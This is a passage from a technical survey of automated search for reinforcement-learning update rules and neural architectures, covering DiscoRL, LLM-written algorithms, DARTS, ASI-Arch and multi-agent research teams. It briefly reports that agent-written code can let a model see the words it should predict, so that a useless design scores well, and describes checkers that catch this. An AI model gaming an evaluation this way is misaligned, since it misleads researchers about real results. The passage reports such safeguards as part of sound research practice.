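| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
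| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six tasks, a poor result for a rule that beat algorithms much newer than DQN in DeepMind's tests. But Gaspard's agents were small, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen and trained for a fiftieth as many steps. Disco103's advantage therefore doesn't extend to every kind of agent and training budget.

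Luo's results were also mixed. On a continuous version of Catch, in which a paddle has to catch a ball, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN led by 0.96 to 0.73. Luo also tested both after reversing the effect of the actions halfway through training. Disco103 led by 0.52 in the area under the learning curve when DQN was still learning from a large store of outdated experience, but DQN led by 0.09 when both had the same storage capacity.

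The rule's long-term memory was useful. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and Disco103 worked across the whole range. With its memory reset after every update, it worked only for factors of 1 and above.

The most worrying result is that all 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong stayed close to the lowest possible score. In a check after a million steps, no unit in the network's first layer responded to any of 18 test images. Luo didn't find the cause, but it may lie in the agent's setup, since the port of the rule closely matched DeepMind's code on the same inputs. Even so, the released rule doesn't automatically work in a new implementation.

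In at least one case, tuning doesn't seem to explain such differences. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a multi-agent version of PPO when an agent's partners are also learning, using a sweep of 432 runs over learning rates and exploration settings. In fresh tests, the best settings for Disco103 were hardly better than the defaults, while tuning clearly improved the multi-agent PPO in one of two environments.

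### Which search method works best

A meta-gradient is only one way to find an update rule. *Evolution strategies* add random noise to the rule's parameters, train an agent with each variant and move the parameters towards the variants that did well. This takes many training runs, but it doesn't require backpropagating through the agent's training and can score an agent at the end of that training. A language model can instead write a rule as code, receive its test results and write another. *Symbolic distillation* searches for a formula that approximates a trained neural rule.

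Goldie and colleagues compared these approaches on several parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, namely PPO's penalty and *optimisers*, which turn gradients into weight changes. The optimisers included a learned one called OPEN. The researchers used o3-mini as the language model and evolution strategies to produce the neural rules in the table.

| Part to learn | Best on training tasks | Best on new tasks |
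|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty, 7 inputs | Neural rule | Language model |
| Simple optimiser, 8 inputs | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN without memory, about 20 inputs | Neural rule | Neural rule |
| OPEN with memory, 20 inputs | Neural rule | Language model |

The language model did well on new tasks in large part because it started from good human algorithms, such as PPO and the standard optimiser Adam, and often stayed close to them. Its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. It also had learning rates tuned for each test environment. Goldie and colleagues couldn't use the language model for LPG because there was no suitable algorithm to start from.

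The language model needed only tens of candidates, whereas an earlier symbolic search for an optimiser had evaluated 30,000. But the language model couldn't make good use of OPEN's many inputs, and many of its attempts produced errors. Symbolic distillation also failed on OPEN. Training a second neural network to imitate the first required no extra experience and sometimes improved results on new tasks, probably because the copy left out some of the original's quirks.

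Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better. Their conclusions about language models are the most likely to be out of date, since o3-mini dates from early 2025 and far stronger models now write code.

### Algorithms written by language models

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, banned the actor-critic design and value functions learned by temporal differences to try to steer language models away from familiar algorithms. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote and combined training programs over ten generations, with 25 training runs to score each candidate. Only GPT-5.2 produced competitive programs.

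The two best programs learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead in it. One trains the policy to imitate these plans, and the other improves the policy by differentiating through them. The table compares them with the best of four standard algorithms on six of the ten test environments.

| Environment | Used in the search | Best standard algorithm | Imitating plans | Differentiating through plans |
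|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The scores overstate the new programs' performance. They come from the peak of each training run, and performance often fell afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues also tuned the programs' settings separately for each environment. They describe the programs as new combinations of existing mechanisms, which fits the description above, since planning with a learned model is an old idea.

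Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, started from working implementations of three standard algorithms and let a language model rewrite up to five components. The search first changes one component at a time, then several together. It gives most candidates a short training run and reserves full training for five finalists. This reduced the compute needed for a search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87.

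RLDiscover improved on its starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, the median gain was 39.8 per cent. But the starting program was weak. On HalfCheetah, the search raised its score from 5,094 to 9,054, still below the 11,002 of a public implementation. When the search began from strong public implementations, the median gain was only 2.6 per cent. Even this may be slightly too high, because the search picked the best of five finalists using the same kind of three-run test that produced the published scores.

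In 16 of 17 tasks, the search replaced SAC's squared error with a loss less sensitive to outliers, which helps to explain the results. The exception was Ant, where the gain was only 1.4 per cent. Li, Ge and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was incomplete, started again from a better program and gained 27.3 per cent.

### Stripping an evolved algorithm down

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model evolves programs, to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of these algorithms, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays against itself and records each action's *regret*, which is how much more the action would have earned than the current strategy did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.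 If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it chooses them with probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

AlphaEvolve developed a more complicated version using four small games. The researchers tested it on these and 14 others, measuring how much a perfect opponent could gain against the final strategy. The new version had the best result on 15 of the 18 games.

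They then removed one part at a time. Without the part that tracks how much regrets fluctuate, the remaining error was typically about seven times as large on the four training games, but only 7 per cent larger on the others. That part had mostly adapted to the training games. Three changes accounted for most of the general improvement:

- The average strategy leaves out the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, when play is still poor.
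- The algorithm quickly forgets negative regrets. By round 1,000 it keeps only a third of a negative regret from one round to the next but almost all of a positive one, so an action that did badly early on soon gets another chance.
- The strategy anticipates the next round by giving extra weight to the latest regrets.

A simplified algorithm with just these changes had about 24 per cent less error on the test games than the original discovery. The researchers looked at test results while deciding what to remove, so the true improvement may be smaller. They ran AlphaEvolve only once, on games small enough to solve exactly and without neural networks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to deep reinforcement learning.

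### Cost, readability and transfer

| Search | Computation | Result | Performance beyond the search tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours | Neural network | Transfers to very different games; mixed results in small independent tests |
| GREMLIN | About 616 GPU-hours | Neural network | Better than an untrained rule, worse than DQN on all six standard tasks |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | About 1,200 GPU-hours per search | Code | From much better to much worse than standard algorithms |
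| RLDiscover | About 87 GPU-hours per search | Code, usually a separate program for each task | Some programs transfer to new tasks |

The hardware differs too much to compare compute exactly, but a university group could clearly run searches with language models. These searches need less compute in large part because they start with human knowledge. DiscoRL's meta-network starts from random weights and has to learn from experience instead, although people supplied its action values.

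A learning rule written as code is easier to check and repair than one stored in a neural network. Li, Schultz and colleagues could find and delete the overfitted parts of their algorithm, whereas Luo had to study Disco103 by resetting and transplanting its memory. But DiscoRL has the strongest evidence of transfer. One fixed rule trained agents in games as different as Breakout and NetHack, and none of the programs written by language models has passed a comparable test.

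*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a closed-loop system in which language models propose, test and revise the algorithms used to train language models. Evaluating each candidate takes a lot of compute, because a change to the algorithm can affect the whole course of training.

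## Automated search for network architectures

Researchers normally design both an agent's network and its update rule by hand. *Architecture search* automates the network's design by testing candidates from a defined set. The outer loop chooses candidates, and the inner loop trains them.

Architecture search can use reinforcement learning as its search method, treating design decisions as actions and the finished network's accuracy as the reward. It can also design the network that a reinforcement learning agent uses. Most of the early work used reinforcement learning to design image classifiers, and far fewer projects have searched for better networks for agents.

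### The parts of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide any search into a search space, a search method and an evaluation method. The *search space* is the set of designs the search may consider. In one early space, each layer of an image classifier had four possible filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, or 64 options per layer. A network with 15 of these layers has about 10²⁷ versions, before counting the ways to connect the layers.

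The *search method* picks which designs to try, and the *performance estimate* measures how good each one is. The estimate accounts for most of the computing time. Li and Talwalkar estimated that training one small image classifier takes about four GPU-hours. Stopping weak candidates early reduced the average to 19 minutes, and reusing weights between candidates reduced it to less than one minute. These faster estimates are less accurate.

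### Reinforcement learning as the designer

The early search space above comes from *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which started the modern field. Its *controller* is a small recurrent network that outputs a design one number at a time. Each number becomes the next input, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The controller can also add skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

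The search then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The reward R is the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. Cubing widens the gaps between good designs, since accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, updates the controller's parameters θ after a batch of m designs:

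$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t} (R_k - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1})$$

Here a_t is the controller's choice at step t and b is a moving average of earlier results. When a design beats this average, training makes all its choices more likely, including any bad ones, so the controller needs many designs to learn which choices helped.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives a total time of three to four weeks, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. These times amount to between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

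The best design found by the search misclassified 3.65 per cent of test images. The best comparable human design misclassified 3.74 per cent, and a more refined one 3.46 per cent, so the search roughly matched human experts. Zoph and Le helped the search by fixing the positions of two layers that shrink the image, and they lowered the error from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent by adding filters to every layer of the finished design.

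### Cheaper searches

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reduced the problem to designing two small modules, or *cells*, that repeat throughout the network. Its best-known result is NASNet-A. The search still trained every candidate separately and discarded the weights afterwards.

Pham and colleagues' method, ENAS, keeps the trained weights and shares them between designs. It treats each design as a path through one large graph that contains every possible operation and connection, so two designs that both connect node 1 to node 2 use the same weights for that connection. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights on designs from the controller and training the controller with those weights frozen. Computing a reward takes one pass over a batch of images instead of a full training run, and the search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU.

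Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without a controller. During their search, every connection computes all the candidate operations and mixes the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

Each operation o has a learned score α, which the softmax turns into a weight. Suppose a convolution, a pooling operation and a skip connection have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can improve them. The objective has two levels:

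$$\min_\alpha \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big), \qquad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

DARTS trains the network weights w to minimise the loss on one half of the training images, and the scores α to minimise the loss on the other half. Training w to completion for every change in α would be too slow, so DARTS approximates the result with a single gradient step, much like MAML's inner loop. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted w and α to the same images, the resulting designs had errors of 3.56 and 4.16 per cent, worse than the best of 24 random designs.

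After the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operation on each connection and the two strongest inputs to each node, then trains the resulting network from scratch. In the example, it would keep the convolution and drop operations that held a third of the weight. The final network can therefore perform quite differently from the mixture that the search optimised. It is also deeper, with 20 cells compared with 8 during the search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that most such methods still search for a repeated cell to keep the problem tractable.

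Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, makes random changes to good ones and drops others. It needs no controller or gradients, but it usually has to evaluate many designs. AmoebaNet, the best-known example, had the lowest error of the searches below and used among the most compute. The figures come from Liu and colleagues, except those for Zoph and Le.

| Search | Method | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
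|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 11,000–22,000 | 3.65 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 4 | 2.76 |
| Best of 24 random designs | None | 4 | 3.29 |

All but the first of these networks were trained with *cutout*, which blanks out part of each training image. Pham and colleagues report that without cutout, the errors of NASNet-A and ENAS rise to 3.41 and 3.54 per cent. Cutout therefore affects the error more than the choice between the four cell searches does.

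### How much does the search contribute?

Early papers compared their methods with very weak random baselines. Pham and colleagues, for example, trained a single random pair of cells. Its error was 6.77 per cent, compared with 3.54 per cent for ENAS under the same conditions. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same search space as DARTS and a similar budget. In one version, they started training more than 700 random designs and repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training. In the other, they trained shared weights on random designs, used those weights to score thousands more designs, and retrained the best from scratch.

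They also tested both versions on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |

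Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS on images and slightly beat it on text. But a second run on text gave a worse perplexity of 56.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92 per cent error, so DARTS probably still had a small advantage. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent conference papers on architecture search and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

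In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) used an even simpler baseline, the average performance of random designs, with no selection among them. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets and trained the searched and random designs in the same way. The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement from search was 0.69 percentage points, whereas changing the training recipe for a fixed set of random designs changed their accuracy by more than 3 points.

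The DARTS search space contains hardly any bad designs. Yang and colleagues trained 214 randomly chosen designs from it, and all had accuracies between 96.2 and 97.6 per cent. The published DARTS result is within one standard deviation of their mean. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, so most of the performance came from the hand-designed arrangement of cells. Retraining the same design with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which is enough to change how designs rank.

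Training choices mattered in language modeling too. Zoph and Le's best recurrent cell had a perplexity of 62.4 with 54 million parameters. Pham and colleagues list an ordinary LSTM from 2017 that used better training methods to reach a better perplexity of 57.3 with only 24 million parameters.

Shared weights add another source of error, because weights that serve many designs don't suit any one of them perfectly. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that the design ranked first using shared weights was typically only the 15th to 19th best after separate training. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) is the most critical, arguing that architecture search "by and large does not work" and that poor statistics had hidden this from researchers.

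That conclusion is too strong. Random search still tests many designs and keeps the best, so *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes it from random sampling, which takes a single design untested. Li and Talwalkar's results show that sophisticated search methods did little better than random search in one search space, but they don't show that testing designs is useless. Yang and colleagues' results are more damaging to the case for search, though they mostly concern methods related to DARTS.

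Some direct comparisons also favour learned search. In *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021), the best designs had CIFAR-10 errors of 19.4 per cent with random search, 13.7 per cent with a controller trained by REINFORCE and 10.0 per cent with one trained by PPO. But these networks were far from competitive, and the comparison retrained only one design per method. *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) mentions a study in which random search matched evolution, but argues that the study's evolutionary method was limited because it could only recombine designs.

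Researchers have since built benchmarks that store or predict the results for every design in a search space, to compare search methods with little compute. The transformer, now the general-purpose architecture, came from human designers, not an automated search.

### Why agents are harder to rank

The return of a reinforcement learning agent can vary greatly between training runs, while the score of an image classifier varies little. Suppose two architectures have true average returns of 100 and 105, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20. With three runs per architecture, the worse one has the higher measured average 38 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 87 runs per architecture.

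*Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (Miao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes two further problems for methods like DARTS, which evaluate operations by the training loss. An agent collects its own data, so one with a poor design can gather uninformative experience and fit it perfectly without ever earning more reward. The loss also includes terms that only assist training, such as the value function's error and a bonus for varied actions, and an operation can lower these terms without improving the policy.

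### RL-DARTS

Miao and colleagues tested whether DARTS works despite these problems. Their method, RL-DARTS, puts the mixture of operations into the part of the agent that processes images. It trains the weights and scores together on the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, without separate validation data. A similar shortcut failed for image classifiers, but overfitting is less of a danger here because the games in the main tests generate unlimited new levels. After the search, the strongest operations form a fixed cell, and a new agent trains with it from scratch.

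The main tests used the 16 games of ProcGen, with IMPALA-CNN, a strong hand-designed network for reinforcement learning, as the baseline. Miao and colleagues report that one cell, found by training on all 16 games together, reached up to 250 per cent of the baseline's performance on selected games. Training the mixture took three times as much compute as training the baseline. With Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, it took 1.5 GPU-days instead of 0.5.

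The advantage disappeared when the search ran separately for each game. The table gives normalised scores averaged over all 16 games. The averages for Rainbow are calculated from the published scores for each game.

| Training algorithm | IMPALA-CNN | RL-DARTS | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.489 |
| Rainbow | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With PPO, RL-DARTS did better than IMPALA-CNN on nine games and worse on five. It scored 0.76 on Plunder, where IMPALA-CNN scored 0.57, but 0.53 on CoinRun, where IMPALA-CNN scored 0.91. Each result comes from three runs, so some of these differences may be noise. RL-DARTS also found networks that did better than the baseline on several simulated control tasks, where the baseline was a much smaller network.

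Random search did much worse than RL-DARTS with PPO, but it could try only three cells in the same time. Miao and colleagues therefore trained 100 random cells on two games, Dodgeball and Maze, and all of them did worse than both RL-DARTS and IMPALA-CNN. Unlike the DARTS space for images, this search space contains many bad designs, so a good search method makes more difference. Even so, RL-DARTS mostly just caught up with IMPALA-CNN, which people had already designed.

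The search failed outright in one run on Dodgeball. The mixture didn't learn, and it produced a cell with so many tanh functions, which can block gradients, that the final agent couldn't learn either.

### NAS-DQN

RL-DARTS finishes its search before training the final agent. In *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks*, Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues (2025) instead change the network while the agent learns. Every 200 episodes, their controller records the average return and picks a design, either at random or from those with the highest recorded returns. The new network keeps any old weights that fit, and the agent discards three quarters of its stored experience.

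Rahmani and colleagues tested NAS-DQN only on balancing a simulated pendulum. The search space has 27 networks, with two to four layers, three possible widths and three activation functions. They compared NAS-DQN with three fixed networks and with a version that always chose at random, using three runs of 2,000 episodes each. They report that NAS-DQN reached a good score about 3 times faster than the fixed networks and 10 times faster than random switching, with higher and steadier returns at the end.

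Learned selection probably doesn't explain these gains. A run can try at most ten designs, and the chance of a random choice falls by only 5 per cent at each change. After nine changes it is still 63 per cent of its starting value, so if it starts near 1, most of the choices are random. The records are also biased because later designs inherit a better-trained agent and tend to score higher for that reason alone. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture during training is "necessary" for the best sample efficiency, but one small task and three fixed networks can't establish that.

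### Gains from hand-designed networks

People have greatly improved agents' networks without automated search. For example, Miao and colleagues note that IMPALA-CNN learned faster and generalised better on ProcGen than the three-layer network that had been standard for Atari.

More recent designs use larger and deeper networks. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) normalises the agent's inputs and internal features and adds skip connections, which lets standard algorithms such as SAC benefit from larger networks. SAC with SimBa matched or beat leading methods on several sets of simulated control tasks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained agents to reach given goals without a hand-designed reward. It used networks with up to 1,024 layers, where earlier agents typically had two to five, and performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task.

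The tasks and baselines differ too much to compare these gains directly with those of RL-DARTS or NAS-DQN. But neither search could have found such networks, because NAS-DQN could choose at most four layers, RL-DARTS could rewire a cell but not change the number of cells, and neither offered normalisation as an option. Language-model agents that write the network's code are less restricted because they can also change the search space.

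## Architecture search by teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent that writes a network as code can add an operation outside any predefined list or connect the parts in a new way. It can also learn more from each design it tries than earlier search methods did. Zoph and Le's controller received one number per design, whereas an agent can read the training curve, error messages and scores on separate tests, and use a failure to decide what to try next.

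*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes HypoExplore, a system that keeps a list of hypotheses about what makes a network good. It gives each hypothesis a confidence score and updates the score as results come in. These scores predicted results better as evidence accumulated. HypoExplore started from a network with 18.91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reached 94.11 per cent. The best of the 24 random designs in the earlier DARTS comparison reached 96.7 per cent, though HypoExplore was searching for lightweight networks.

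Letting agents write code freely also creates new ways to fail. The code may crash, or it may give a language model access to the words it is supposed to predict, so that a useless design gets an excellent score. Many parts of these systems are there to catch such errors before they waste a training run.

### ASI-Arch

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models redesign DeltaNet, the fast-weight layer that uses the delta rule. Their system, ASI-Arch, repeatedly proposes, tests and analyses designs. It picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and shows the language model four others for variety. The model then writes a modified layer and gives a reason for the change. A checker rejects proposals that repeat an old idea or let the layer use future text.

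Next, the system trains the new network. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and fixes the code. The system stops any run that is less than half as fast as the baseline or has a suspiciously low loss. Another agent compares the results with those of related designs and writes down what seems to have helped. The system also looks up relevant entries in a knowledge base that people compiled from about 100 papers.

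Each design's score is the average of three parts:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big]$$

The Δ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, and the function σ limits how much a very large improvement counts. The last term is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance.

The search and its follow-up tests took about 20,000 GPU-hours:

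| Stage | Parameters | Training text | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | – |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art based on their own comparison at 340 million parameters. They also report that the number of such discoveries grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. But any search shows this pattern if a constant share of its candidates meets a fixed threshold, and in this search 76 per cent of candidates met the first threshold.

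At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2. The claim that ASI-Arch improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 does is based on these averages. The weakest of the five finalists scored 51.11, below Mamba-2. The five gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.29 points on new ones, so part of the improvement was probably specific to the search tests.

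Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. Gated DeltaNet, a stronger design than DeltaNet in most comparisons, scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but 0.58 points lower at 1.3 billion. In the final comparison, every network also trained on the same amount of text, which favours slow designs. The five finalists trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have processed between a fifth and a half more text.

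A design's results in small models were a poor guide to its results in larger ones. The largest reduction in training loss relative to Gated DeltaNet was 0.26 at 20 million parameters but 0.08 at 340 million. The leading design at the smaller size had an advantage of only 0.03 at the larger size, while the advantage of one of the weakest small designs rose from 0.02 to 0.04.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the search found something general. ASI-Arch condensed its best designs into rules about routing and gating, then applied them to three other kinds of layer. One of them, GLA, improved from 45.6 to 47.6 per cent at 340 million parameters, and the other two gained 0.35 and 0.14 points.

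The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the program that beat the world's best Go players. *ASI-ARCH Does This Hold Up*, a commentary on that version, dismisses its tone as "pure hype" but accepts that the engineering is real. It describes the system as "a very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator". This fits the evidence, since ASI-Arch can test many modest variations on a known design, and some of them are slightly better.

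### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, tested agents with different amounts of freedom. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to combine basic building blocks into networks with a few million parameters. The researchers then scaled up the most promising designs to as many as 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures, some transformers and others mixtures of attention and Mamba layers. At 1 billion parameters, the best transformer improved accuracy by 2.4 per cent and the best mixture by 3.8 per cent over the architecture of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta.

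Llama 3.2 is an easy baseline for such a search to beat, however. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) had already used small models to find hybrid designs that outperformed it by about 2 per cent. The AIRA designs also outperformed Composer's, a more relevant comparison for judging what the agents added.

AIRA-Design had 20 agents write new attention mechanisms. Their designs fell slightly short of the best human results on two long-text tasks, coming within 2.3 per cent on document matching and 2.6 per cent on text classification. The agents did beat their baselines when they recombined known parts instead of inventing new ones.

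### Autoresearch and the value of free-form code

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* uses only one agent and one GPU. The agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. The measure is *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. As Garry's List explains in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. It also penalises slow designs, which get through less text in that time.

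The agent may change anything in the program, including the architecture, the learning rates and the batch size. In the original demonstration, it reached about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 trials. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 in the AIRA-Design experiments later reached 0.968.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested how much of this improvement requires a language model. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's program, including the network's depth and attention-window pattern, and let standard optimisers adjust them. Every method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. In the table, TPE and CMA-ES are statistical methods that learn which regions of the search space give good results.

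| Method | Mean of best bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting program | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search over the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 |

TPE, an optimiser that adjusted 14 settings, did as well as a strong Opus agent that could rewrite the whole program. The 0.0002 difference between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. Agents did much better when they could edit code than when they had to pick settings, where they did worse than random search. Several language-model methods also kept proposing networks that didn't fit in memory, even though they could see that earlier ones had failed. Access to a record of failures therefore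 doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from them.

The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search, but a language model is given its internal state and may replace its proposal in 30 per cent of trials. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a first network and a search space around it, and a conventional algorithm explores that space. Ferreira and colleagues used language models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better alone.

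### A team of sixteen researchers

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reported a search by 16 agents. All ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a different profile of about 2,000 words on a field such as Bayesian filtering, computer memory or streaming algorithms. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2, the fast-weight layer with separate gates for erasing and writing.

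In each iteration, one agent proposes a change and states what result would count against it. Two reviewers check the mathematics and the novelty without knowing who wrote the proposal. The proposing agent then revises it, another agent writes the code, and a network with about 150 million parameters trains from scratch. Each design gets the same amount of computation and may take at most 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline, so a slow design gains no advantage. The proposing agent then studies the result, updates its private notes and shares any general lessons. The search ran for 80 iterations and evaluated 63 designs. The other proposals failed before producing a usable model.

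A design's *utility* U is its average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 on language modelling, common-sense questions and retrieval, with each measure scaled before averaging. An agent earns a reward only if its design has a higher utility than the best design known when the iteration began, and the reward is the difference.

After every agent has had one turn, the system treats them like the arms of a bandit. It gives the next turn to the available agent i with the highest score

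$$A_i = \bar r_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

Here r̄ is the agent's average reward, N is its number of completed turns and c is 0.25. Older results count for less in both r̄ and N, losing half their weight after 32 further iterations. The square root favours agents that have had few turns.

Suppose one agent earned 0.5 on its first turn and the other 15 earned nothing. Ignoring the loss of weight, its score is 0.92 and theirs is 0.42, so it gets the next turn. If that proposal fails, its score drops to 0.55, which is still the highest, so it gets another. After a second failure its score is 0.41, just below the others' 0.43, and another agent gets a turn. A large success therefore gives an agent two more turns to build on it.

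### Context-First DeltaNet

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector m to the fast-weight matrix W. The matrix returns a different answer for each query, while the vector adds the same amount to every answer. Without the gates and scaling factors, a write at key k with value v has these steps:

$$\delta = v - (Wk + c\,m), \qquad m \leftarrow m + c\,\delta, \qquad W \leftarrow W + (1-c^2)\,\delta\, k^\top$$

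In these equations, c is a learned weight, unrelated to the c in the selection rule. The two memories first predict the value together. The vector then stores part of the error δ, and the matrix stores the rest.

For example, if both memories are empty, c = 0.25 and the value is 16, then the error is 16, so m becomes 4 and adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to every answer. The matrix stores the other 15 under the key. Reading at that key returns 16, and reading at a key with no overlap returns 1. If the matrix came first, it would store all 16, leaving no error for the vector to reduce.

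The full layer also lets the matrix decay but not the vector, and measures keys relative to a learned reference point. The vector's share of each correction is small, starting below 1 per cent, so this is a modest change to the existing layer.

Four agents contributed to the design. The specialist in linear attention added the vector, adapting an idea from a published design. Another agent introduced the reference point, and one with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. A later version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but worsened the other two measures. In response, an agent specialising in predictive representations reversed the order.

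### Results at two sizes

Liu, An and colleagues evaluated the design more thoroughly at 150 million parameters and then trained it again at 1.3 billion. The table compares it with Gated DeltaNet-2. Lower perplexity is better, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

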